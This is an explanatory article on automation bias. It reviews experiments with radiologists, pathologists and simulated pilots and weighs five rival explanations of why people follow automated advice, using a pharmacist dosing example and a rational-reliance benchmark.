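# Why people over-rely on automated advice: experiments that test the rival explanations

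## What automation bias is and why error rates do not explain it

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of searching and judging for oneself, and so to repeat the aid's errors. An aid here means any automated source of alerts, diagnoses, advice or answers, such as a cockpit warning panel, a program that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray, or a chatbot. Psychologists introduced the term in the 1990s while studying pilots in flight simulators, and it is now also used in medicine and law. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to build their systems so that the people overseeing them can "remain aware" of the tendency. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that it is the only psychological bias the Act names.

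People can make two kinds of error with an automated aid. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not report it. For example, a writer sends off a letter with "form" where "from" should be, because the spell-checker accepts both words. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when the same writer lets the spell-checker turn a client's unusual surname into a common noun. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on some of the early experiments, uses the term "commission error" for two quite different behaviours, following an automated directive without verifying it against other information and following it in spite of contrary indications.

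Complacency is checking an aid less often or less carefully than its reliability warrants. A shopper who has twice caught the self-checkout till overcharging, and still never reads the receipt, is complacent. Overreliance is accepting the aid's output when it is wrong. A student who runs ten sentences through a translation program and hands in all ten, two of them mistranslated, has over-relied on two. Because complacency describes how someone checks and overreliance describes the result, either can occur without the other. The shopper may go a year without being overcharged again, and the student may have checked every sentence with a dictionary and still missed both errors.

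The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence, describes automation bias as over-relying on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information". This is narrower than the definition above because it includes a claim about the user's thinking, and so leaves out people who never opened the contradictory information. The report also says that evidence of automation bias in tasks done with generative AI has accumulated since the previous edition in January 2025.

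### Three ways of measuring it

The most direct measure of automation bias compares how often people err when the aid is wrong with how often people err on the same task without an aid. The unaided group matters because people miss things anyway. In the first experiment that Skitka reports, 80 students flew simulated flights, some with an automated monitor that announced events and some without. The monitor failed to announce six of the 100 events, and the experiment compared the two groups on those six. The same comparison was not possible for commission errors, in which people follow a false instruction from the aid, because students without a monitor received no such instructions.

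In diagnosis the comparison is easier, because a doctor can read the same scan twice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who looked for aneurysms, weak spots in the brain's arteries, with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times.

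Researchers can also count how often people switch from a right answer of their own to the aid's wrong one. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and two weeks later to do it again with an AI's estimate on the screen. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that a common DNA test requires. In 38 of the 560 aided judgments, about 7%, an expert who had been right switched to the wrong side when the AI was also wrong. In 29 others, an expert who had been wrong switched to the right side when the AI was correct. The 560 include judgments in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start, so the rate of harmful switches must be higher among cases where the expert began right and the AI was wrong. But estimates of this kind vary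 from one attempt to the next, and some experts would have crossed the 25% line on a second look without the AI.

Where the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far people move as well as whether they switch. The usual yardstick is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the person then moves:

weight of advice = (final answer − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

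Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, a program puts the number at 160, and the person settles on 130. The weight is (130 − 100) / (160 − 100) = 30 / 60 = 0.5. It would be 0 if the person stayed at 100 and 1 if they adopted 160. A final answer of 90 moves away from the advice and gives a negative weight, while 175 goes past the advice and gives a weight above 1. If the first guess was 160, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined.

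Giving advice a high weight is not in itself a mistake. If the adviser is as accurate as the person and errs independently, the best way to combine their two estimates is to average them, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. People usually give other people's advice less weight than it deserves, and Rosbach and colleagues cite a typical figure of about 0.3. The pathologists in their own study gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.51, on a variant of the measure that always lies between 0 and 1. Rosbach and colleagues call this a moderate anchoring effect, meaning that the pathologists started from the AI's number and their final answers stayed near it. The result fits that explanation, but it fits equally well if the pathologists thought the AI was about as good as a colleague and split the difference on purpose. Because the AI's estimates were often close to the truth, a careful second look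 at the image would also have moved some answers toward them.

### The mammogram experiment

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) calls the experiment in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) the clearest experimental estimate of the bias in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard grading that guides what happens to the patient next. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

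| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These are very large differences, and even the most experienced readers lost more than a third of their accuracy. But the study compared readings made with right and wrong suggestions and had none made without AI, a limitation the researchers acknowledge, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. The gap therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. If inexperienced readers would have rated half the mammograms correctly on their own, about 30 points of their 60-point drop came from being misled by wrong suggestions, and the other 30 from losing the help of right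 ones. Sánchez adds that twelve errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient's care depended on the readings.

It is unclear whether the inexperienced readers followed the suggestions too much. A reader who copied all 40 would have got 28 right, or 70%, while the inexperienced readers' percentages work out to about 62% over the same cases. They could not have known that copying every suggestion would have given them a better score.

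The drop from 79.7% to 19.8% fits all five current explanations of automation bias. The readers may have copied the category on the screen to save effort, or the suggestion may have drawn their attention away from the part of the image that contradicted it. They may have seen that part but overruled themselves because they thought the machine was more capable. They may have started from the suggested category and adjusted too little, or tried less hard because they felt that the system shared the responsibility. All five would lead to the same wrong rating, and none implies a particular size for the drop, so a fall of 60 points is no better evidence for one of them than a fall of ten would be.

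Comparing novices with veterans does not settle which explanation is right either, because the two groups differ in several ways at once. Veterans can check a suggestion with less effort, know where to look, have less reason to think the machine is better than they are, start from a firmer opinion, and are probably more used to answering for the result. Bengio and colleagues also leave the question open. They mention overlooked cues, belief in the system's superiority, a preference for mental shortcuts, and anchoring on the first suggestion. They also cite an experiment in which people made fewer corrections to an AI when correcting it took more effort, and people with a favourable attitude toward AI made fewer corrections too.

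Which remedy will help depends on the cause of the error. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) shows this for computer prompts that mark possible cancers on a mammogram. Suppose a reader with prompts misses a cancer that the same reader would have caught without them. The reader may have cut the search short after checking the marked spots. Or the reader may have found the cancer but taken the missing mark as a sign that it was harmless, although the designers never meant the prompts as a diagnosis. Or the reader may have come to require stronger signs before recalling a patient when the computer marks nothing, which can be sensible because a clinic can handle only so many recalls. Requiring readers to write down a provisional verdict before they see the prompts might prevent them from cutting the search short. But it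 would do little about the raised threshold, and the extra step might add to the time pressure that shortens searches.

Alberdi and colleagues found signs of the bias even in readers who said they mistrusted the tool, and they argue that the word "over-reliance" itself encourages a misdiagnosis. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* offers a little support from users' own accounts. Radiology residents who changed a rating after seeing an AI's output gave reasons that divided fairly evenly into three groups: the AI had pointed to a finding they had overlooked, they trusted it more than their first judgment, or the reason was something else or unclear. People are not always good judges of why they changed their minds, so this is weak evidence about the true proportions. Still, there is no reason to expect every changed answer to have the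 same cause.

### What it takes to tell the explanations apart

An experiment can test two explanations against each other by changing something that matters under only one of them. Suppose researchers repeated the mammogram study and told half the radiologists that the suggestions came from a program and the other half that they came from a senior colleague. If people defer to machines because they are machines, the first group should copy more of the wrong categories. If people copy only to save effort, both groups should copy equally often, because checking the image takes the same time in either case.

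To test the effect of the label, the experiment has to keep everything else the same. The screen that Dratsch and colleagues used included a heat map, a coloured overlay on the image. If the program's suggestions came with a heat map and the colleague's came as a bare number, participants might copy the program more because the overlay drew their eye rather than because they respected machines. The heat map would be a confound, a second factor that changes along with the one under test and could explain the result.

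Confounds are hardest to avoid when researchers measure a factor without manipulating it. The inexperienced radiologists gave the supposed AI a median of nine out of ten for accuracy and themselves two out of ten for skill, Diagnostic Imaging reports, and Dratsch and colleagues suggest that low confidence may have left them open to bad advice. But the study did not manipulate confidence, and the less confident radiologists also knew less about mammograms, which could have caused both their low confidence and their copying of the AI. It can also be unclear which factor causes the other. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists who felt surer of an aided answer had moved further toward the AI, which could mean that confidence increases reliance or that agreeing with a computer is reassuring.

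The same experiment did manipulate time pressure. Every pathologist judged half the images against a ten-second countdown, with the order assigned at random, and the average weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.48 to 0.54. It is reasonable to conclude that the countdown caused the rise. The result does not show how, because a time limit makes checking take up a larger share of the available time, leaves more of the image unexamined and allows less adjustment away from the AI's number. Manipulating a factor can establish that it has an effect, but to choose between explanations, researchers must manipulate a factor for which those explanations predict different effects.

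In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers, who read 60 cases without AI and the same 60 with it six weeks later. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their eyes also settled on points in the image slightly less often with AI, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47. Unlike the 2023 experiment, this study has an unaided baseline.

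The study also has a confound: the unaided round always came first, so the AI's effect cannot be separated from that of anything else that changed over the six weeks. On normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly flagged, the readers did better in the second round, correctly clearing 39%, up from 21%, which would be odd if they were simply following the AI. A general reluctance to recall patients in the second round, whatever its cause, would produce both the missed cancers and the fewer false alarms. The gaze data are averaged over the whole image, so they don't show whether a reader ever looked at the tumour. A reader who never looked there fits the attention account, while one who studied the spot but dismissed it because the AI had not flagged it fits the authority account. Telling these apart requires a record of where each reader looked on each missed cancer, and some way of finding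 out whether the reader took in what was there.

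## Five explanations, a benchmark, and what each predicts

Suppose a hospital pharmacist reviews doses that a program suggests. For one patient, the program suggests 500 mg of an antibiotic based on last week's blood test. This morning's test shows that the patient's kidneys are failing and will clear the drug slowly, so the right dose is 250 mg. The new result is in the patient's record, two screens away, but the pharmacist approves 500 mg. Each of the five explanations gives a different reason for this mistake.

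### The five explanations

Under the effort account, the pharmacist took a shortcut. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, the psychologists who coined the term "automation bias", proposed this in 1996. In their definition, people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves thinking. "People like to take short cuts," Skitka said in an interview for Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The pharmacist could find the blood test and work out the dose in a few minutes, but the program has already supplied an answer, and answers of that kind are nearly always right.

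The shortcut can be partial. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) distinguish people who adopt the aid's answer at once from people who do some thinking of their own but give the aid's answer too much weight. They cite an experiment in which pilots who received a poor flight plan from a computer explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received none. The pilots may have been saving effort, but the plan could also have had this effect by fixing their idea of a good route. The effort account does not require the adviser to be a machine, and Dzindolet and colleagues expect people to use a human's decisions as a shortcut in the same way.

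The attention account starts from the fact that people can attend to only a few things at once. Its best-known statement is a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A pharmacist with a ringing phone and a queue at the counter attends to the things that no machine is handling. The blood test is not on her mind at the moment of approval, so she never decides to skip it. Or she may open the record and look at the new result without taking it in, which is known as looking without seeing.

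Parasuraman and Manzey's findings support this account. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and practice did not eliminate it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which would be odd if people only needed to try harder. That conclusion is a little too broad, because Skitka found that explaining the bias to students reduced their commission errors, though not their omission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey's full model also includes characteristics of the person, the situation and the aid.

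A pharmacist who defers to the machine's authority understands that the blood test points to a lower dose, but concludes that the program must have taken into account something she missed. This is discounting, which means taking in the evidence against the aid and following the aid anyway. In Mosier and Skitka's version of the authority account, people trust the automated system more because they think it is more reliable.

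Dzindolet and colleagues found that people expect more of machines than of other people. The researchers told students that they would look for a camouflaged soldier in 200 photographs, with help from either a computer routine or a previous participant's decisions, and that this aid was imperfect. Before seeing the aid at work, the students predicted that the computer would make about 14 errors (93% correct) and the human about 46 (77% correct). Guessing would give 50% correct.

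High expectations do not always lead to high reliance. *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids* reports three later experiments by the same group, with nearly 275 students. Participants said they favoured automated aids over human ones, but in practice they under-used the automated aids more. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that people compare the aid with themselves, so a pharmacist who thinks the program is excellent will still overrule it if she thinks she is better. Skitka's flight simulation also fits poorly with the authority account. The students with an automated monitor all remembered that their other instruments were always accurate, and on average they estimated the monitor's accuracy at about 82%, when it was 94%. They still followed about four of its six false directives, so the reason was not an exaggerated opinion of the monitor.

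The anchoring account comes from research on judgment in general. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and then what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen 10, and 45 among people who had seen 65. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number in front of them and adjust too little.

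A pharmacist who anchors reads the blood test, sees that 500 mg is too much, and reduces the dose until it seems acceptable, at perhaps 400 mg. The dose is still too high, even though she checked the evidence, believed it and acted on it. The wheel experiment is strong evidence for this account because the wheel had no authority and its number saved nobody any work. Anchoring explains errors with doses and percentages, where there is a scale to adjust along, better than it explains omission errors, where the aid stays silent and gives no number to start from.

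Finally, the pharmacist may have tried less hard because she felt that the program shared responsibility for the dose. People tend to make less effort in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people in groups of three thought of 75% as many uses for a common object as they did when working alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when watching for brief flashes on a screen, a task much like monitoring an automated system. If people treat the program as a member of the team, they may loaf with it too.

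Dzindolet and colleagues explain the mechanism using the psychologist James Shepperd's theory of motivation. It holds that people work hard when they think that their own effort is needed, that the group's success will bring a result, and that the result is worth the trouble. In one experiment they cite, groups of nine loafed when listing uses for a knife, which is easy, but not when listing uses for a detached doorknob. A very reliable aid could make a person's effort seem as unnecessary as one more use for a knife. Dzindolet and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, and with an automated aid it is usually clear what the human did, as when the pharmacist signs her name to every approval.

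### When relying on an aid is rational

Following an aid that is sometimes wrong can be the right policy. Suppose the program is wrong once in every 500 doses, and a full check takes three minutes. Checking every dose would take 25 hours for each error found. If the drug can kill in overdose, the hospital should pay for those hours. If it is a mild skin cream, the pharmacist should spend the time on other work. If she skips the check on the cream and the dose turns out to be wrong, she has over-relied on the aid, but her decision not to check was still reasonable.

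The benchmark is rational reliance, which means checking an aid only as much as its reliability, the stakes, and the time and effort of checking justify. Roughly, a check is worth making when the harm it can be expected to prevent outweighs the time and effort it takes. Calling someone's reliance a bias implies that they checked less than this or gave the aid more weight than its accuracy justified.

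Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised the point in 2000 as an objection to research that inferred complacency from the faults operators missed. An operator who divides attention optimally among several instruments may rarely check a reliable one, and will then miss some faults that appear between checks. To show complacency, researchers must first work out how often the operator should have checked. Otherwise they blame the operator for behaviour that "may rather be the fault of poor systems design", according to a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*. Aerossurance also describes a proposal by the safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones to drop the word "complacency" and ask whether the person failed to perceive the risk or perceived it and accepted it. A pharmacist who approves a dose without knowing that the program can use old blood tests needs information, while one who approves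 it knowing this has made a judgment about risk, which may be good or bad.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* proposes the missing standard by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a simulated flight where one of several tasks is automated. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently. But they became more efficient over time, which does not fit the idea that a reliable machine had made them complacent. Surprisingly, the best pattern of looking in this model was the same however reliable the automation was, which shows how much a judgment of "too little checking" can depend on the penalties the model assumes.

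A separate benchmark sets how much weight people should give the aid's answer once they have seen it. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared people who had a 93% reliable aid with several statistical models of joint decisions, including an ideal user who combines their own judgment with the aid's answer as well as possible. People often do worse than that ideal, usually because they use the aid too little. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) describes this under-use as the general tendency with diagnostic aids. But a person who uses an aid too little overall can still follow it in some of the cases where it is wrong.

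This makes some well-known results harder to interpret. In one of the soldier experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, students saw the computer's verdict before giving their own. They erred on 27% of the photographs where the computer was wrong and 13% of those where it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues take this as a sign that people over-rely on the aid more than they neglect it. But an ideal user would also err more often when the computer was wrong, because each photograph appeared for only three-quarters of a second and it made sense to give the computer some weight. Another result from the same experiment is harder to defend as rational. Students whose computer was right 90% of the time did not rely on it more than students whose computer was right 60% of the time. Perhaps they had forgotten how accurate it was, since the researchers told them only early on.

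Skitka's simulation comes closer to a clear case of bias. The students knew that their instruments were always right, so any instruction that the instruments contradicted had to be wrong. The monitor still helped overall, as students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. But the students with the monitor would have done even better by glancing at the instruments after each announcement, provided that this did not hurt their performance on their other tasks too much.

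### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how six changes would affect the number of wrong doses the pharmacist approves if a single explanation accounted for all of those approvals. The last column shows the effect on a pharmacist who relies on the program rationally.

| Change | Effort | Attention | Authority | Anchoring | Responsibility | Rational reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
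| A human's name on the same advice | No change | No change | Fewer | No change | No change or more | No change if accuracy is known to be equal |
| Cheaper checking | Fewer | Slightly fewer | No change | No change | Fewer | Fewer |
| Higher stakes | Fewer | Fewer if she has attention to spare | No change or more | No change | Fewer if she would bear the blame | Fewer |
| Contradicting evidence beside the advice | Fewer | Fewer if she takes it in | No change | Little change | Fewer | Almost none |
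| Answering before seeing the advice | Fewer | Fewer | Little change | Fewer | Fewer if the first answer counts | Fewer |
| Having to justify the decision | Fewer | Fewer if she has attention to spare | No change or more | Little change | Fewer | Fewer if errors now cost her more |

Labelling the 500 mg dose as a senior colleague's suggestion is the same test as relabelling the mammogram advice, and only the authority account predicts fewer wrong approvals. The number is still the same anchor, and a pharmacist who loafs may approve more wrong doses because a colleague, unlike a program, can share the blame. So a human label separates the authority account from the other four, as long as the pharmacist believes the colleague and the program are equally accurate.

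Now suppose the pharmacist can bring up the morning's blood test with one click instead of a search through two screens. If she was saving effort, she will check more often. If she defers to the program, she will click, read the result and approve 500 mg anyway. If she anchors, she will click and settle on 400 mg. If her attention is on the phone call, the easier access will help only a little, because she must still think to check.

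Putting the blood test in the same box as the suggested dose means she no longer has to decide to look, which should help a distracted pharmacist much more than the click did. If the click alone prevents most of the errors, the obstacle was probably effort, but if the click does little and the shared box does a lot, it was probably attention.

If someone approves a 500 mg dose with the blood test right beside it, the error can't come from failing to search for the evidence. Skitka used this reasoning to design a set of experiments on commission errors. They tested whether people follow a false directive because they never look for other information, which she calls "short-circuited analysis", or because they notice the other information and discount it. Giving the directive and the other information equal prominence removes the need to search, but a wrong approval could still come from looking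 at the evidence without taking it in. To rule that out, researchers need to ask people afterwards what the evidence was, or find some other sign that they understood it.

Raising the stakes should separate the effort explanation from authority and anchoring. If pharmacists over-rely on a program to save effort, they should be more willing to spend a few minutes checking its advice when the patient is a newborn, for whom an overdose would do more harm. But a pharmacist who thinks the program knows best has no reason to trust it less when more is at stake, and may rely on it more. Anchoring should also persist, since Tversky and Kahneman found that paying people for accuracy did not reduce it. Dzindolet and colleagues, whose framework emphasizes motivation, suggest that over-reliance "may not exist at all" in combat, and mention Gulf War soldiers who said they had turned their automated systems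 off. The anecdote is weak evidence, because the soldiers may simply have thought the systems were bad. Dzindolet and colleagues point out that their own experiments could not test the idea because the rewards never varied.

In the next version, the pharmacist enters her own dose before the program shows its suggestion. She has now done the work and looked at the blood test, and she starts from her own 250 mg. Four of the explanations therefore imply fewer errors, although a pharmacist who expects the program to catch her mistakes might be careless with her first answer. If she defers to authority, she could still see the program's 500 mg, assume she made a mistake, and switch. Frequent switches would support the authority explanation only if she was confident in her first answer, because an unsure pharmacist might reasonably change her mind.

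Dzindolet and colleagues tested the two orders in separate studies. When students saw the computer's verdict before answering, over-reliance was more common than neglect. In the other studies, students answered first, and at the end they chose whether their own answers or the computer's would determine how many cafeteria coupons they earned. Even among students who had learned that the computer was far more accurate, 81% chose their own answers. The order may not explain these opposite results, because one study measured errors on photographs and the others measured whose answers students chose to determine a reward. A student might prefer to be rewarded for their own work regardless of when the advice appeared.

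The last change is to make the pharmacist write a reason for every approval. If she had been leaving the responsibility to the program, she now has to take it back. If she had been saving effort, a thorough check may be less trouble than explaining a bad dose later. If she had been deferring to the program's authority, she can write that the program recommended the dose. A demand for reasons can therefore distinguish responsibility from authority, but it is poor at distinguishing responsibility from effort. To do that, researchers would have to change how responsible people feel while keeping the penalty for errors the same. This is difficult because making someone answerable for an outcome usually gives them more to lose.

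The effort account and the benchmark predict changes in the same direction in nearly every row. A pharmacist who takes shortcuts and one who checks exactly as much as she should will both check more when checking is easier or the stakes are higher. Finding that people respond to effort and stakes therefore does not show whether they are biased. The two differ in how much checking they predict, but researchers can judge whether people check enough only if they know how much time and effort a check takes and how much harm an error does. They don't need to measure these when the screen already shows evidence that people know is more reliable than the aid. Using that evidence takes almost no effort, so a rational person would make almost no errors, and frequent errors would suggest bias.

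### Where the explanations overlap

Effort and attention are hard to separate because both can explain why people fail to check. Dzindolet and colleagues describe a 1993 flight simulation in which people over-relied on automation for a monitoring task only if they also had two manual tasks to perform. They attribute this to effort, since having more tasks makes it more trouble to do any one of them well. Parasuraman and Manzey explain competition between manual and automated tasks in terms of attention. The result supports both explanations equally. Wickens and Dixon, whose view Alberdi and colleagues report, combine the two, suggesting that operators know the aid is imperfect and choose to depend on it to save their mental resources for other work. A cleaner test would give people a single task, plenty of time and a tedious way of checking. If they still skipped the check, competition from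 other tasks could not be the reason.

Another ambiguity is that labeling an adviser as a machine can change how accurate people think it is as well as how much they defer to it. If the pharmacist thinks that programs are right 93% of the time and colleagues 77%, as the students did, it is rational for her to follow the program more often, even if she has no special respect for machines. To isolate deference, researchers would have to show people that the two advisers have the same track record and confirm that people believe it. Even then, the label may affect reliance in other ways. In one of the coupon experiments, 44% of the students with a human aid explained their choice to rely on themselves as a moral obligation, for example that it was fairer to be paid for their own work, compared with 17% of those with an automated aid. People may rely less on a human adviser because doing so feels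 like taking credit for someone else's work.

Responsibility and authority overlap as well. In Dzindolet and colleagues' framework, people who think the aid is better than they are will trust it more and also feel that their own effort is dispensable, so one belief contributes to both mechanisms. Questionnaires are unlikely to separate the two. Among the 39 students in Skitka's simulation who had the monitor and were included in this analysis, those who said it let them off-load responsibility made more commission errors (r = 0.66), but the correlation was almost as high for the belief that the monitor helped them respond accurately (r = 0.59). The students also answered after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had done rather than why.

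## Whether missed problems and wrong actions have the same cause

Omission and commission errors look like results of the same habit. If they share a cause, anything that strengthens or weakens it should push both error rates in the same direction. An intervention that reduced one rate without changing the other would suggest separate causes but not prove them, because the two errors arise in different situations and researchers count them differently.

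### Both errors in the same students

Skitka's first flight experiment measured both errors in the same people. Each student flew eight flights of a little over eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and pressing a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. Half of the students had an automated monitor that told them what to press. It failed to report six of the 100 events and gave six directives that the map or gauges contradicted.

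Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Those with the monitor also followed 3.92 of the six false directives, or 65%. Nearly half of them followed five or six, and only one student followed none. (One passage of Skitka's report says that aided students detected 65% of the silent events, but 2.44 misses out of six means they detected 59%. Aviation Today's account of the published paper also puts the misses at 41%.)

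Students seem to have been worse at resisting false directives than at noticing silent events, but the scoring was more lenient for silent events. Skitka counted any button press as noticing the event, even if it was the wrong button. This may be why students without the monitor responded to 97% of the six silent events but responded correctly to only 82% of the 88 ordinary ones. With a false directive, pressing the button the monitor indicated was enough to count as an error. Commission errors had no unaided baseline here. A separate study mentioned in Aviation Today comes closer to providing one. In that study, 75% of crews with automatic sensing shut down an engine, apparently by mistake, compared with 25% of pilots who used paper checklists.

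The students also had more time to catch a silent event. A gauge stayed in its red zone for up to ten seconds, and a glance at any point in those ten seconds was enough. To catch a false directive, a student had to look between reading it and obeying it. Suppose a student glances at the gauges at random moments, once every 11 seconds on average, and takes five seconds to obey a directive. The chance of no glance during a given stretch of time is then:

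- silent event: e^(−10/11) ≈ 40%
- false directive: e^(−5/11) ≈ 63%

These are close to the real error rates only because the 11 and the five were picked to fit, so the match is not evidence of what the students did. The example does show that one habit, looking at the gauges too rarely, can produce two quite different error rates.

If the monitor had freed students to attend to other tasks, those who had it should have kept the symbol closer to the target in the joystick task. Their tracking was not significantly better, and they found the experiment just as difficult as the others did. This counts against the version of the attention account in which manual tasks draw attention away from the automated one, but does not rule it out, because a modest improvement could go undetected with about 40 students in each group. The monitor could also have led students to pay less attention to the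 gauges without paying more to the joystick, for example by watching the panel where its messages appeared.

Students with the monitor did not report making less effort either, but this is weak evidence against the effort explanation. The questions asked whether they had tried to improve their tracking and respond faster, and a student who obeyed every directive instantly without checking any could truthfully have said yes.

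The table shows how the beliefs that students with the monitor reported after the flights correlated with the two errors (N = 39).

| Belief about the monitor | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| It helped me respond accurately | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| It let me off-load responsibility | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Estimated share of events it failed to announce | −0.32 | −0.28 |
| Estimated share of its directives that were wrong | −0.35 | −0.44 |

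Every belief in the table is related to both errors in the same direction, as expected if the errors had a common cause. The correlations with commission errors are mostly stronger, but in a sample this small, a correlation of 0.44 is compatible with a true value from about 0.14 to 0.66. However, students who said the task was easy made more commission errors, and Skitka mentions no such link for omission errors. Skitka also does not report whether the students who made many errors of one kind made many of the other, which would be more direct evidence.

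Skitka's summary of the last two rows seems to be backwards, since it describes the students who thought the monitor most reliable as the least likely to make errors. The students estimated how often the monitor failed, so a negative correlation means that those who thought it *less* reliable made fewer errors. Distrust may protect people from errors. Alternatively, students who checked the gauges may have caught more of the monitor's failures, and so made fewer errors and knew that it failed more often.

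### Training that reduced only one error

A second experiment is better evidence because Skitka changed the conditions instead of asking about beliefs. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in 48 pairs, all with the monitor. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped watch the instruments and worked through multiplication problems.

One group of students learned that they *could* check the monitor's directives against the instruments, and a second group learned that they *must*. A third group also learned that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, and heard an explanation of both errors and how to avoid them. Half the students saw "Verify" beside every directive.

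Explaining the errors to students reduced their commission errors to an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.31 among students told only that they must check and 3.84 after the ordinary training. The training had no significant effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor the second person significantly changed either type of error.

The training result is weak evidence that the two kinds of error have separate causes, because the experiment had little chance of detecting an equal effect on omission errors. Training cut commission errors by about a third, and a cut of a third in omission errors would be only about 0.6 of an error. With a standard deviation of 1.81 and about 32 crews in each training group, the experiment would have missed a cut of that size more often than it found one. About half of the crews made no omission errors, so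 they had no room to improve.

The training may also have been easier to apply to directives. A student who has learned to check each directive gets a reminder every time one appears. But nothing on the screen reminds a student to look for an event that the monitor has not announced, and the joystick needs constant attention. So missed problems and wrong actions could both come from students' willingness to leave everything to the monitor, and training that reduced this willingness could still have shown an effect only when there was a directive to check.

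It is less clear that explaining the errors works better than ordering people to check. Skitka reports the difference between 2.59 and 3.31 as significant. But if the groups were equal in size, the reported standard deviations make the difference only about one and a half times its standard error, which chance could easily produce.

The result for pairs is hard to interpret because a second person should catch more problems, but social loafing should reduce each person's effort. These effects may have cancelled out, or both may have been small, especially since the second student was busy with arithmetic. In the published account of the crew experiment, Skitka also found that teams were no better than people working alone at avoiding either error.

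### Cancers that the computer did not mark

Radiologists seemed at first to show the omission error without the commission error. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) studied computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram. An earlier British trial with 50 readers had found that CAD did not significantly change how many cancers they caught or how many healthy women they recalled. But CAD missed few cancers in that trial, so the trial showed little about what readers do when the software fails. Alberdi and colleagues therefore put together a set of 60 mammograms, half with cancer, in which CAD had failed to mark 20 of the 30 cancers.

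Twenty readers went through the set with CAD and caught only 52% of the cancers. That rate was so low that the researchers suspected the cancers were simply hard to see, and they asked 19 other readers to read the same set without CAD. The table shows how often each group chose to recall the patient for more tests.

| Mammogram | Where CAD placed marks | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD |
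|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | On the cancer | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer | Only elsewhere | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer | Nowhere | 21% | 46% |
| Normal | Somewhere | 8% | 13% |
| Normal | Nowhere | 6% | 12% |

When CAD marked nothing, detection of cancers fell from 46% to 21%. The researchers judged that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram, and without those six, detection fell from 54% to 33%. But false marks on normal mammograms did not lead to more recalls. Readers with CAD recalled slightly fewer of those patients, though the difference was not significant.

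Readers with CAD recalled fewer patients in every row, even when CAD had marked the cancer correctly. The odds of recall (the chance of recalling a patient divided by the chance of not recalling her) were about a third as high with CAD as without it for unmarked cancers, and roughly half as high in the other four rows. Some of the gap could therefore exist because the two groups differed in how readily they recalled patients in general. The researchers could not assign readers at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. The missing marks probably did some harm too, since the gap was largest for unmarked cancers.

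A general reluctance across the group to recall anyone would also hide commission errors if it cancelled out any extra suspicion that false marks raised in readers. Taib and colleagues' eye-tracking study has the same problem.

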